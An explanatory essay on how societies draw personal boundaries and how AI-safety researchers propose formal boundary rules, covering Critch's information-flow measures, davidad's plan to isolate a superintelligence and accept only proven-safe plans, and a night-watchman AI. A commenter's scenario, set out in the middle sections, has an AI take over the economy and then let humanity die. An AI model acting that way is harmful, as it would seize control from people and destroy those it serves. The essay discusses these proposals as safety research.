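# Cultural differences in personal boundaries, and how much of them an AI must learn to respect people

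## What a boundary norm is and why AI systems need to handle it

A personal boundary is a limit that others may not cross without permission. It can protect the body, home, belongings or standing of a person or group. Standing is the regard people can claim from others, which an insult damages. Societies draw these limits in different places, and differ on when the limits stop applying and what happens when someone violates them. AI systems increasingly do work that involves people's homes, accounts and bodies, so their designers have to decide how much of this variation a system must learn in order to respect the people it deals with.

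The rules for walking across a stranger's unfenced meadow are a simple example of how boundaries differ between places. In Sweden anyone may walk over privately owned land as long as they keep off growing crops and out of a private zone around each home, according to *The Right of Public Access* (2025), a guide from Naturvårdsverket, the country's environmental protection agency. Under the common law of North Carolina the same walk is a trespass, a rule the state's supreme court laid down in *John Dougherty v. William Stepp* (1835). Stepp had gone onto Dougherty's unenclosed land with a surveyor and chain carriers and measured part of it, claiming it as his own, but he marked no trees and cut no bushes. The trial judge found no trespass, but the supreme court held that every unauthorised entry is a trespass, whether or not the land is fenced, and that the law presumes some damage from it,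 even if only trodden grass.

The two walks can be physically identical, so a machine with perfect sensors but no knowledge of either place's rules could not tell which one was wrong. A robot with somewhere else to walk could avoid offending in either country by staying off all land it has no permission to enter. That approach fails when the machine has to advise a hiker or decide whether someone on a security camera is an intruder, because a system that reports Swedish berry pickers as trespassers is wrong about their rights. The two places still agree on a good deal, including that a stranger may not wander through the crops or up to the kitchen window. It is an open question how far an AI could get by relying on such agreement and how much it would have to learn place by place.

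### The parts of a boundary norm

A boundary norm is a society's shared rule, legal or informal, about where a boundary lies and what crossing it means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) defines norms in general as social rules that mark out what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for members of a community in different situations. They range from bans on theft to rules about how close people may stand while talking, and boundary norms occur at both ends of that range.

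A crossing is an act that passes a boundary, whether or not the act is wrong. A surgeon and a knife attacker both cross the boundary of the skin, but the surgeon's patient agreed to it. American trespass law also treats entry and permission as separate questions. Under the American Law Institute's *Trespass to Land and Intent Required for Trespass to Land*, part of a 2021 draft restatement of American property law, the landholder has to prove an intended entry, and permission is then a defence.

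A boundary norm has five parts, and the law of land supplies an example of each.

1. The holder is the person or group whose permission counts. In American trespass law that is whoever possesses the land, which may be a tenant and not the owner.
2. The reach is how far the boundary extends. The private zone around a Swedish house has no fixed width: it shrinks in hilly or thickly wooded country and grows on open, flat ground, and a hedge, a ditch or the edge of a forest may show where it ends.
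3. The crossing acts are the things one may not do without permission. On the same Swedish ground a walker needs nobody's leave and can usually pitch a tent for a night or two, while a group with several tents needs the landowner's permission, and so does anyone riding an electric bicycle off the road.
4. The waiver is a word, sign, relationship or custom that permits a crossing, such as the landowner's yes to the group with the tents.
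5. The remedy is what the crosser owes, or what others do, after a wrongful crossing: an apology, a payment, a punishment. In the American draft, a walker who makes a reasonable mistake about where a property line runs still owes compensation for any harm. Many states keep punitive damages for people who trespass wilfully.

Which part a rule belongs to is not always obvious. One could describe the Swedish meadow as outside the owner's boundary, or as inside a boundary that the law has waived for people on foot. The choice matters when the owner objects. A Swedish landowner may close a private road to cars, but walkers keep their right to use it. An AI that looked only for the owner's wishes would miss the walkers' right.

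### A guest at the refrigerator

Noriko Inoguchi, a Japanese student, spent eight weeks of 2004 with a family in Missouri, and at first she was afraid to open their refrigerator. "It's not your stuff, so you don't touch it," she explained to her host's daughter, who wrote about the visit in the Southeast Missourian's *Culture exchange* (2008). When Inoguchi's parents later came to visit, she opened the refrigerator to help with dinner, and her mother asked what she was doing. Inoguchi told her that in America, "we're considered part of the family."

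A host family can already owe a student some of the food on its shelves, so it is less clear than it seems that the family holds this boundary. Under the *Host Family Handbook* of Edmonds College, an American college that places foreign students with local families, the families agree to supply food for three meals a day and show students how to help themselves, in return for a monthly payment.

How far the boundary reaches varies more. For Inoguchi, it began at the refrigerator door. For Bouchra Moujtahid, a Moroccan student whose essay the college reprints, it covered all the food in the house, even an apple. She reasoned that since she would not help herself to her host's purse, she could not help herself to her host's food. Under the college's sample house rules, the student may eat almost anything at any time unless it is marked or the family is saving it for a special occasion.

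People differ on which acts cross the boundary. Inoguchi's mother was startled that her daughter had opened the door, even though she had taken nothing for herself. In Michigan Public's *Why good houseguests don't actually 'make themselves at home'* (2025), the American etiquette teacher Elaine Swann advises that a guest told to "make yourself at home" need not ask for a drink of water or an extra napkin, but should not eat all the snacks in the pantry.

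Most of the trouble comes from the waiver, the permission to cross a boundary. Between close friends it can go unspoken. *Open hearts, open fridges*, by the Associated Press reporter Ryan Lenz, describes a book by Will Miller and Glenn Sparks, who use the term "refrigerator rights" for what friends have when they may take a soda without asking. A host has to tell a newcomer, who may misunderstand. *A Relational Approach to International Education Through Homestay Programs* (Kobayashi and Viswat, 2015) reports a survey of 64 Japanese students who had stayed with English-speaking families, and of 24 American host families. One student's host mother had said to take anything from the refrigerator, as a member of the family would. The student had expected to be served, and could have taken the offer as a refusal to look after a guest. Kobayashi and Viswat think the offer may have sounded cold,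 and they attribute the students' reluctance to *enryo*, the habit of holding back so as not to presume on another's goodwill.

The opposite mistake is also possible. The Japanese Language Blog's *Intercultural Presence of a Refrigerator* (2020), by an organiser of American homestays, retells a story found online in which a Japanese host told a foreign visitor to eat as much as he wanted, then faulted him for doing so. The story is third-hand and proves little about Japanese hosts, but it is plausible. An invitation can permit less than it literally says, and a guest from another culture has no way to tell when it does.

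Mistakes in a kitchen usually need only a small remedy. Under the sample rules at Edmonds College, a student who breaks a dish need only mention it, so that nobody goes looking for it. The college wants the family to call if a student keeps breaking house rules after a talk. The sociologist Erving Goffman thought that apologies should be in proportion to the offence, a claim that Heritage, Raymond and Drew (2019) find hard to substantiate. Goffman also treated requests as apologies made in advance. Someone who says "Could I take one of these?" is asking permission to cross a boundary and making some amends for crossing it.

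This evidence consists of a newspaper feature, a personal essay, a small survey and some advice, so it can't establish how many Japanese or Moroccan guests would feel as these students did. But Moujtahid's case suggests that giving people facts may not solve the problem. She had known many Americans in Morocco and had been briefed on American informality both before she left and after she arrived, yet she still went hungry in her first weeks, with food in plain sight. An adviser who told her, correctly, that American hosts mean what they say would have been repeating what she had already heard, and might have helped more by telling the host to put a plate in front of her.

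### Law, custom and moral claim

A boundary may be backed by a law, an informal norm, or a moral claim, which people have on others whatever their law or custom grants them. Elster (1989), in *Social Norms and Economic Theory*, distinguishes law from custom by who enforces it. Specialists enforce legal norms and would lose their jobs if they did not, while members of the group enforce social norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) compares these informal rules to a grammar, which defines what is acceptable although nobody designed it.

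The three often coincide, as they do for an unprovoked beating, but they can also differ. Custom may forbid things no court would consider. Inoguchi, for example, found it rude to call her host mother "Brenda", and added a Japanese honorific to the name when introducing her to her parents. Law may also be stricter than custom. *Benign Boundary Violations*, Duncan Sabien's essay on friendship and social convention, describes a lease in Berkeley, California, that charged tenants 80 dollars a night for any visitor who stayed beyond two nights. The property manager admitted that the term was absurd and that he did not expect anyone to obey it, but he wanted it in writing in case the tenants turned out badly. Sabien compares this to speed limits, which most drivers break slightly and which the police invoke when something else has gone wrong.

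The law can also hold people liable when they have done nothing morally wrong. The American Law Institute draft makes a walker liable for crossing land that he had no reason to think was somebody else's, while criminal trespass typically requires that he knew he lacked permission or recklessly disregarded the risk. Established customs can also wrong people, as norms that discriminate against women and minorities do. So an AI trained only on statutes would read the Berkeley lease literally, while one trained only on what people commonly do and approve of would learn discriminatory norms as well as table manners.

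Individuals also differ from their own society's norm. Sabien distinguishes the boundary a person would choose for themselves from the one set by convention, and guesses that the conventional boundary falls roughly where ninety per cent of those present will come to no harm. He offers no data for that figure, but the general pattern is plausible without it, because most people would tolerate or even enjoy some things that convention forbids, and a minority suffer from things it allows.

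### Safety and respect

AI researchers' interest in boundaries comes partly from a fear of catastrophe, meaning death or irreversible loss on a large scale. Respecting the particular person a system is dealing with is a further aim, and a rule that prevents catastrophe may fail to achieve it. A household robot with a rule never to injure anyone or damage anything could have followed it in Moujtahid's host family while she went hungry out of politeness. Stepp's surveying party would have followed it too, since the court could find damage only by presuming that they had trodden some grass. Conversely, good manners do nothing to prevent disasters, since a system could address every customer by the correct title while emptying their bank accounts.

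Preventing disasters probably takes less local knowledge than respecting everyday boundaries. Anyone can see that poisoning a town's water wrongs the people who drink it, but judging whether a guest may open the refrigerator takes some knowledge of the household and the guest. The harm from a mistake certainly differs too. A guest who opens the wrong door can apologise, and that normally settles the matter, but an apology can't make up for a poisoning. This favours coarse rules for the gravest cases. A rule too crude for a dinner guest might still be worth having as a guard against disaster, and working badly for dinner guests would not count against it in that role.

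Chatbots encounter boundary norms when they talk with users in many countries, because a form of address that puts one user at ease may insult another. They also give advice about boundaries, and a student who asks what "help yourself" will mean abroad needs an answer that fits both the country she is leaving and the one she is going to. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with a user's accounts and tools, can cross boundaries themselves. An agent may open a shared folder, read a spouse's message while looking for a calendar entry, or spend from a joint account. The user's permission may not be enough, because other people's boundaries may also be involved. Robots work near bodies and inside homes. One that lifts patients has to deal with norms about who may touch whom, and one that fetches milk has to deal with norms about who may open the refrigerator.

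Researchers and philosophers disagree about what such systems would need to know. One view is that an AI could follow a rule against crossing boundaries that can be stated and applied without knowing any society's norms. This view draws on the AI researcher Andrew Critch's warning, in the *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, that by a boundary he does not just mean a social norm. Others hold that local norms fill in or even create the boundaries, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2025) accordingly argues in *Alignment is social* that AI systems should align with the shared and changing norms of the societies they join. A third view would have the AI rely on what each person says about their own boundaries. This fits Sabien's remark, made about friends rather than machines, that only the recipient can judge whether a crossing was benign.

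## The case for one boundary rule that depends on no society's norms

Robert Nozick, an American political philosopher, thought people have limits that no society gave them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he pictured these limits as a line around each individual in a moral space, and he called an act that passes the line a border crossing. The line holds even where there is no state or law, but the person inside can consent to a crossing. Nozick thought that paying compensation was not enough to make it permissible to do things like break someone's arm without consent, because people would still fear it even if they knew they would be paid. He also took the line as a limit on what each agent may do, so nobody may violate one person's rights to prevent several violations elsewhere.

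Judith Jarvis Thomson gave the body a similar place in *The Realm of Rights* (1990). She called an intrusion into someone's body a "trespass" when it infringes a claim they have against the intruder. On her account, such claims can give way when enough is at stake for other people, though whoever infringes one may still owe the holder something. She also distinguished distress that a noise or smell causes directly from distress that depends on what the victim believes, and argued that people have no claim against distress that comes only from their beliefs. This distinction supports a rule meant to hold everywhere, because a blow does much the same to a body in any country, while the hurt of an insult depends on beliefs that people pick up from those around them.

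### A boundary as a limit on information

Neither philosopher explains how a machine could locate a boundary. Critch tried to locate boundaries by measurement. In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), his examples are a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a firewall, the gap between two social groups that keep apart, and a national border. Each roughly separates causes on one side from effects on the other, and Critch thinks an observer can detect that separation without asking anyone what they value.

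The mathematics is in Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022). He divides the complete state of the world at each moment *t* into four parts:

- $V_t$, the inside of a living system, which he calls its viscera
- $A_t$, the active boundary, meaning the features of the boundary that the inside mainly controls (the system's actions)
- $P_t$, the passive boundary, meaning the features that the surroundings mainly control (its perceptions)
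- $E_t$, the environment, which is everything else

For a locked house, the occupant and her belongings are the inside, the lock is part of the active boundary, the doorbell is part of the passive boundary, and the street is the environment.

Critch then restricts how these parts influence one another from one moment to the next. The next state of the inside and the active boundary can depend on the current state of the inside and of both parts of the boundary, but not directly on the environment. The next state of the environment and the passive boundary can depend on the current state of the environment and of both parts of the boundary, but not directly on the inside. Statisticians call a set of variables that separates two sides in this way a Markov blanket. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* explains the same idea in plain language. It starts with two chains, a person who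 influences their own next moment and an environment that influences its own, and places the boundary between them.

Real boundaries leak, so Critch measures the leaks. Infiltration is influence that gets in without passing through the boundary, and exfiltration is influence that gets out that way:

$$\mathrm{Infil}(\phi) := \mathrm{Agg}_{t\ge 0}\;\mathrm{Mut}_{W^{\omega}\sim\phi}\big((V_{t+1},A_{t+1});\,E_t \;\big|\; (V_t,A_t,P_t)\big)$$

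$$\mathrm{Exfil}(\phi) := \mathrm{Agg}_{t\ge 0}\;\mathrm{Mut}_{W^{\omega}\sim\phi}\big((P_{t+1},E_{t+1});\,V_t \;\big|\; (A_t,P_t,E_t)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{Mut}(X;Y\mid Z)$ is conditional mutual information, the number of bits of uncertainty about *X* that disappear when someone who already knows *Z* learns *Y*. The symbol $\phi$ stands for a probability distribution over whole histories of the world, $W^{\omega}$ for a history drawn from it, and $\mathrm{Agg}$ for any way of combining values at different moments, such as an average or a maximum.

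Suppose a fair coin decides each minute whether a caller is standing outside the house. If one is, the bell rings a minute later, and the occupant unlocks the door a minute after that. The street affects the house all the time, but infiltration is zero because the present state of the occupant, the lock and the bell is enough to predict the occupant and the lock a minute from now. Knowing whether a caller is outside would not improve that prediction.

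Suppose the caller is instead a burglar with a copied key. He doesn't ring, but uses the key whenever the coin comes up heads, and a minute later the lock is open. Someone who knows only the state of the house has one bit of uncertainty about whether the lock is about to open, and looking at the street removes all of it, so infiltration averages one bit a minute. If the key works only half the time, the average drops to about 0.31 bits. Exfiltration works the same way in the other direction. A neighbour who uses a heat camera to record whether the occupant is awake gets information that the occupant never sent out by lamp or voice.

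One can calculate these numbers without knowing which country the house is in, which makes the approach attractive. But measured infiltration oddly falls to zero if the burglar comes every minute without fail, because there is then no uncertainty about the lock for information about the street to remove. One could fix this by choosing a distribution that includes worlds where he stays at home, but someone would have to decide which worlds to include.

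Critch adds a condition that makes room for permission in the theory. A living system has to follow some decision rule, a function $r_\theta: V\times A\times P\to\Delta(V\times A)$ that takes the current state of the inside and the boundary and gives probabilities for the next state of the inside and the active boundary. The rule can describe the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. The system also has to act in ways that keep the rule true of it, which is roughly what staying alive and in charge of itself means. Critch imagines two single-celled paramecia, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. DNA crosses Bailey's boundary, but Alex has not violated it as long as Bailey's own decision rule opened the membrane. On this account, a waiver differs from a forced lock in that the holder's own decision process, rather than something else, opens the boundary.

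### What davidad wants from boundaries

David Dalrymple has put more weight on this idea than any other researcher. He writes as davidad and directs a safe AI programme at ARIA, a British government research funder. In his plan, the Open Agency Architecture, people would isolate a superintelligent system and take from it only plans for limited tasks, each with a proof that it meets certain safety criteria, including respect for human boundaries.

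Davidad's plan depends on what he calls the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, which *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* reproduces. It holds that people can find a set of features of possible futures, simple enough for humans to understand, such that humanity very probably survives if all of them stay near zero. It also holds that keeping them there is feasible with technology within scientific reach. Most of the features would be violations of Markov blankets. The hope is that a short list of prohibitions will be much easier to write down than everything people care about. It would also cover much less. According to a summary of the plan in the compilation, the system would stop people dying of violence or pandemics but not of cancer, since a tumour grows inside the blanket.

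In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a written exchange with another researcher, davidad says his ultimate aim is to formalise rules against doing harm, disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding humans from cooperation. He agrees that boundaries will not cover everything, and that clean air and clean water would probably need separate treatment.

That concession answers part of an objection in the compilation. A commenter describes an AI that takes over the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops maintaining it. Everyone dies, although the AI has crossed no one's boundary. The compilation's author replies that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft. That reply works only if the AI made a promise. A separate guarantee of basic resources, of the kind davidad accepts, handles the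 case better, but the rule then has to include a list of things people need as well as boundaries.

By 2026 davidad had changed his mind about how much anyone would have to write down. In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026), a debate with Gabriel Alfour, he argues that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the leading language models grasped what it means to be good, as a student can grasp calculus and still make mistakes in the exam. Alfour replies that the models give contradictory answers depending on the prompt. In Vals and davidad's *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism* (2026), davidad predicts that independent minds would discover and broadly agree on principles that value non-coercion and multiculturalism. He doubts that they would all agree on one person, one vote, because it is hard in general to say what counts as one individual. The same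 difficulty affects boundaries, since anyone applying a rule about limits around individuals must first identify the individuals. Language models are also weak evidence about independent minds, because they learned from human writing.

### Why very different agents might agree

Critch defends the rule partly because it is measurable and partly because he expects agents with little else in common to settle on it. He argues in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* that agents can agree more easily on things they can all observe, and that information flow is easier to observe than what somebody wants. Boundaries also help with bargaining, because two parties can negotiate freely only if each has something to fall back on should the talks fail, such as a home that others leave alone. Critch labels the idea speculation, adding "I think there's a theorem here."

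Critch takes this idea further in *Acausal normalcy*, where he considers civilisations that can never contact one another but can reason about what the others would accept. Respecting a boundary means approaching only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. Critch compares the norm of getting someone's consent before entering their home with the norm of learning and copying each season's fashions. Many people feel that the fashion norm is shallower, and he thinks this is because only the home norm concerns a boundary. A commenter on the essay finds it plausible but far from clear that boundaries would matter so much to distant civilisations, and says that Critch has produced little compelling mathematics to support the idea.

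Critch's fullest argument so far is *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026). It borrows from the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate without talking. Two people who have to meet in Paris tomorrow and both know that the phones are down will probably each go to the Eiffel Tower at noon. Critch asks whether members of every kind of successful civilisation would call stealing good or bad if each were trying to give the most common answer. He defines stealing, without mentioning any legal system, as violating an agent's resource boundaries without permission in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls what.

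Critch argues that anything that makes plans and keeps stores needs some of its arrangements to stay as it left them, which gives a short and general case for a norm against stealing. It is hard to describe a working civilisation that openly holds stealing to be good, because its members would put so much effort into guarding things. Intelligent beings would notice that it is much easier to argue against stealing than for it, and would expect others to notice too. "Bad" therefore becomes the obvious answer to whether stealing is good or bad, as the Eiffel Tower is the obvious place to meet in Paris. Critch means only that stealing counts against an act, other things being equal. He leaves room for local variation, and he says that questions about sex and gender are much harder to settle this way because they depend on human biology and history.

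A reader of *Schelling Goodness* objects that a civilisation happy to rob outsiders would find the question about stealing badly put, because its members would readily agree on two answers: stealing from their own group is bad, and stealing from other groups is good. Critch, who had anticipated something like this, argues that such a civilisation already bans theft among its own members and could see that wider circles of cooperation would need the same ban. That may be true, but it doesn't help much with AI, because an AI could see this too and still count humans as outsiders. Critch himself distinguishes recognising a norm from following it, and in *Acausal normalcy* he strongly suspects that AI systems would not discover and obey such norms automatically.

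In *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbitrary coordination norms* (2023), Jonas Hallgren looks for support in poker. Some players practise "angle shooting", using deceptive moves to draw information out of the others, for instance by seeming to match a bet while putting in less than the full amount. If the table tolerates this, the honest players leave for a table that doesn't. Hallgren compares it to an iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which cheating is the better choice in any single round but players who keep meeting can do better by cooperating. He argues that groups that respect boundaries attract cooperative members and outcompete groups that don't. He adds that a breach does more damage the more the victim trusted the boundary, because it upsets more of their predictions.

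Hallgren gives no worked model, and his mechanism works only if players can leave. An agent too strong to be hurt by others has less reason to care whether they leave. The commenter on *Acausal normalcy* makes a similar point about being nice so that others will be nice in return. In the poker example, nobody can tell that a player has put in too few chips without knowing the rules of poker. So although the pressure to respect boundaries may well be universal, as Hallgren thinks, the boundary he describes exists only because of a local set of rules.

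These definitions depend heavily on what people expect. The perfectly regular burglar causes no infiltration, Hallgren measures a breach by how much it surprises the victim, and Critch's definition of stealing excludes predation and parasitism where everyone stably anticipates them. A serf whose lord takes a third of every harvest can predict the loss exactly. If predictability stands in for permission, such a rule will tend to allow whatever a society has got used to.

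### A night watchman

Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025) proposes giving a superintelligent AI a very narrow version of such a rule. The name comes from the night-watchman state, an idea popularised by Nozick, which protects people from violence and theft, keeps its monopoly on force and does little else. Neyman would apply this idea to countries, with an AI that prevents invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the building of rival superintelligences that might overpower it, but leaves ordinary murders to the police. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would first warn Russia that the attack could not succeed and then, if necessary, destroy the weapons without injuring anyone.

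The proposal assumes that people already know how to build an AI they can trust, and Neyman presents it as a way to get through a dangerous period until people can make wiser decisions. davidad sketched a similar watchman in 2022 and proposed judging it by how the worst-off citizen fared, counting both violated boundaries and any shortfall in basic resources.

Even with so few duties, the watchman would run into disputes about their limits. A commenter asks whether trespassing or squatting counts as violence, and what the watchman should do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people. Neyman had already allowed that the major powers might have to write in an exception for Taiwan before they would sign. For other unclear cases, he suggests something like a court, or instructing the AI to predict what a chosen panel of people would agree on. He also wants the watchman to stop extortion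 in negotiations, such as the United States threatening to draw pictures of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal. An AI that knew nothing of Islam would see only a threat to make some drawings. So the watchman would need knowledge of particular cultures once it had to judge threats as well as armies. The exception for Taiwan would come from a bargain between powers and could not be derived from measuring information flow.

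### Surgeons, breath and fetuses

A commenter on the compilation argues that a simple ban on crossings can't be right because it would forbid a surgeon's incision. The author replies that there is no conflict if the patient has consented, but a machine would need some way to tell. In his exchange about boundaries, davidad imagines an overzealous protector that stops a blade from entering someone's skin and so leaves a tumour in place. He thinks the answer lies in what Critch calls boundary protocols, procedures through which people can open their own boundaries to each other. He says these would be strictly better than his own version of the idea if they could be made to work, but he does not see how to fill in the mathematics.

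The paramecia example shows that a protocol would have to capture whether the holder's own decision process opened the boundary. That process is harder to read in human patients. They consent by signing, nodding or holding out an arm, and legal systems differ on which of these is enough for surgery. A general rule could require consent and still depend on local knowledge to recognise it. Another commenter asks whether euthanasia would always be a violation if bodily boundaries rest on the continuation of life. A protocol based on consent would allow it, but a rule based on survival would not. Davidad's injunctions against harm and against disrespecting autonomy can therefore conflict, and measuring information flow more accurately would not settle which should take priority.

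Some boundary crossings seem justified without consent. The same critic of the compilation says that killing Hitler in 1940 would have been ethical by most standards. The compilation considers letting the rule minimise the total number of violations, but backs away because that comes close to utilitarianism. Nozick refused to make minimising violations the goal. An AI given that goal might commit some violations itself to prevent more. If it instead treated boundaries as limits on its own conduct, it might have to stand by while others violated them. Thomson takes a position in between, allowing an infringement when the stakes are high enough, but someone would still have to tell the AI how high the stakes must be.

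Breath is a problem because people inhale each other's carbon dioxide. The commenter who raised euthanasia asks whether that is acceptable, and whether putting a little alcohol in someone's food would be, or a lot. Infiltration doesn't distinguish these cases. If the boundary is the outer layer of the body, a blade has to be in the skin before it reaches an organ, so an observer who knew the exact state of the skin, including the blade, could predict the wound without looking any further out. A stabbing would then register no more infiltration than a breath. Critch's condition that a living system keeps itself going does distinguish them. A fatal dose of poison ends that process, and another person's breath ordinarily does not.

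This gives a threshold for poisons that physiology can set without reference to custom, but it gives no threshold for a neighbour's music at two in the morning. The sound enters through the ears, which are part of the passive boundary and are working as they should, and the listener survives. Nozick thought everyday pollution could not simply be banned, and that a society should permit polluting activities whose benefits outweigh their harms and see that the people harmed are compensated. To apply that test to the music, people have to agree on what a quiet night is worth.

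Fetuses raise the question of when there is a second holder. Critch's formalism can describe systems nested inside one another, as cells are inside a body, but it doesn't determine which of them have claims of their own. In his debate with Alfour, davidad says that moral weight grows during development, from almost none in the first few weeks to a great deal once the fetus could survive outside the womb. He adds that technology for incubating fetuses changes the question. Alfour objects to "almost none", since the early weeks matter a great deal to many people, and he doubts that a machine able to incubate a three-month fetus would change much morally. They agree about the biology, so describing more exactly where one organism ends and another begins would not resolve their disagreement, and a rule that depends on no society's norms would have to take a side or leave fetuses out.

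The rule handles property least well. A commenter on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* notes that boundaries could formalise property rights or the limits of a municipality, but that culture, local law and custom draw those lines, and they vary wildly. The commenter guesses that boundaries which emerge without culture, law or custom may be enough for preserving life, and suspects that the researchers intend nothing more. That is the fair reading of the proposal, because its supporters want people to stay alive and in charge of themselves around very powerful machines, and have not promised that the machines will also follow local customs.

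On that reading, Critch's list of examples is too long. Skin and cell membranes belong on it, because an organism maintains them whatever its neighbours believe. The fence around the yard should be left off, because its legal effect depends on where it is, as with the meadows in Sweden and North Carolina. For such cases, the commenter suggests building systems that follow the boundaries the law already protects. These systems would be easier to deploy, but they would have to learn the law of each place they worked in.

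## Views on which local norms fill in or create boundaries

There are two views of how local norms relate to personal boundaries. On the first, which could be called the outline view, people everywhere need roughly the same things kept from others, and local norms settle the details. On the second, the creation view, a boundary exists only once enough people accept a norm. In an unfamiliar place, an AI that held the outline view could assume that the people around it have a boundary somewhere and look for it, while one that held the creation view would have to find a norm before assuming that a boundary exists.

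### Privacy behind thin walls

Much of the evidence for the outline view comes from the American psychologist Irwin Altman. In a 1977 review of ethnographic studies, he asked whether privacy exists in all cultures, looking especially at societies that seemed to have almost none or a great deal. He also looked at how in-laws, spouses, and parents and children manage their contact with each other. Farrall (2008), in *Global Privacy in Flux*, quotes his later description of privacy as an "interpersonal-boundary process", in which people open themselves to others or close themselves off as circumstances change. By this definition, people can also have too much privacy, as lonely people do.

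The Mehinacu of central Brazil appeared to have very little privacy because they lived close together around a small circular plaza, but they used secret paths and clearings in the surrounding woods to get away from one another. Javanese families whose houses had no fences kept others out through etiquette and by hiding their feelings. The Ngadju Dayak of Borneo lived several families to a building, but they slept apart, ate at different times and had strong norms against intruding. The Conversation's *What's private depends on who you are and where you live* describes a Kekchi Maya village in southern Belize around 1980, where large families dressed and had sex in a single room. The houses were full of gaps, but people preserved modesty by not looking. A robot in that village would need to learn this norm, because it could not work out where to point its camera from the walls alone.

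The Tuareg of the Sahara seem to be at the opposite extreme, since the men veil all of the face except the area around the eyes and nose. In *Social distance and the veil* (1984), the anthropologist Robert Murphy argues that the veil lets a man stay somewhat aloof in company without isolating him or making him anonymous. If Murphy is right, a Tuareg man gets from his veil some of what a Mehinacu villager gets from a clearing in the woods.

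Altman concluded that people in every culture regulate privacy, but by means specific to their culture. That is plausible, though privacy regulation may seem universal partly because he defines it so broadly. Farrall lists four kinds of mechanism in Altman's scheme, which are words, body language, features of the environment such as clothing and territory, and cultural norms. Almost any custom that affects contact between people fits one of them. Casajus (1985) similarly objects that Murphy's idea of social distance among the Tuareg is too broad to explain why the women go unveiled, although they too must keep some distance. An AI deciding whose bare face it may photograph needs the detail that the general theory leaves out.

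The review still suggests that a lack of walls and doors does not show that people are open to all comers. Gauvain and Altman, in *A Cross-Cultural Analysis of Homes*, describe houses by how they show residents to be both accessible to others and out of contact with them. The lack of a word for privacy also proves little. The usual Chinese translation of "privacy" is *yinsi*, a recent word formed from characters meaning "hidden" and "personal" or "selfish". Pronounced with a different tone, the same syllables mean "shameful secret", and Western writers who leave out the tone marks have sometimes confused the two. Farrall thinks the word's recent origin does not show that China simply imported the concept.

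Klitgaard (2024), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Privacy*, suggests that societies share an outline of privacy because natural selection gave humans mechanisms for controlling what others learn about them. On this account, such control mattered because rivals and allies act on what they know, and cultures then developed their own ideas of privacy around the mechanisms. To test part of the theory, Klitgaard asked 300 Americans online to judge short stories in which one person learns another's medical information. Their judgments depended on whether the person eavesdropped intentionally, whether the information was passed on, and who received it. The results fit the theory, but they can't show that the mechanisms are universal, because all the participants lived in one country. The study also didn't test the theory's prediction that the significance of particular facts varies with culture,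 because every story used medical information, which Klitgaard chose because Americans commonly consider it private.

### Kant on things outside the body

Altman's outline concerns access to people, while the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein defends an outline of rights taken from Immanuel Kant. In *Force and Freedom* (2009), Ripstein begins with one right that everyone has just by being a person, the right to be independent of other people's choices as far as everyone else can be too. This right automatically covers your body. Someone who snatches an apple out of your hand interferes with you, and you can explain why without relying on a law about apples.

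Once you put the apple down, taking it no longer involves touching you, so it wrongs you only if the apple is yours even when you aren't holding it. Kant thought people must be able to have such rights, since otherwise they could pursue their purposes only with what they were holding. But he saw three problems with these rights in the absence of public law. First, someone who claims a field places everyone else under a duty to keep off it, and no private person has the authority to do that to equals. Second, people who accept the claim can disagree in good faith about where the field ends, and neither one's judgement binds the other. Third, no one has to keep off other people's things without some assurance that others will do the same. He concluded that rights to things remain provisional until lawmakers, courts and officials act in everyone's name, and that people who can't avoid one another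 have a duty to set up such institutions.

This argument accounts well for the meadows in Sweden and North Carolina. Owning a field does not by itself determine whether a stranger may walk across it, so two legal systems can give different answers without either being mistaken. The argument also limits what lawmakers may decide: they could not make one person the property of another, since that would destroy the independence that law exists to secure.

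However, some questions about bodies, such as how close a stranger may stand or how much a surgeon must explain, seem to need a public answer as much as the question of where a field ends. This blurs the contrast between bodies as having fixed boundaries and things as having indeterminate ones.

In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), Ripstein imagines letting himself into your home while you are out and napping in your bed, on sheets he has brought with him. He thinks this would wrong you even though it would do no harm, because he would be using what is yours for a purpose you did not choose. A philosopher who thinks that norms create property can agree that the nap is wrong, but must give a different reason.

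### Thomson and Scanlon

In the summer 1975 issue of *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, Judith Jarvis Thomson and Thomas Scanlon disagreed about how much convention contributes to privacy. *Privacy, intimacy, and personhood* quotes Thomson's remark that "nobody seems to have any very clear idea what" the right to privacy "is", and she thought it was not a single thing. Her simplifying hypothesis, as course notes from Pomona College explain it, is that every privacy right is already part of some other right, over one's person or one's property. Thomson thinks that owning a watch gives you the right that others not take it or even look at it without your permission, which you give by wearing it in public. She thinks people likewise have a right not to be looked at, which they waive by walking down the street but keep indoors, so someone who looks through their walls with an X-ray device violates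 it.

For Thomson, the rights already exist, and custom at most affects how people waive them. Scanlon agreed that there is no one overarching right to privacy, but according to the Pomona College notes on his reply, he thought privacy rights share a foundation in people's interest in being free from certain kinds of intrusion. Conventions protect this interest by marking out zones, which can differ between societies. Examples include the home and a dinner party where guests may not ask about each other's salaries. Inside a zone, people can get on with their activities "without the necessity of being continually alert" for someone watching or listening.

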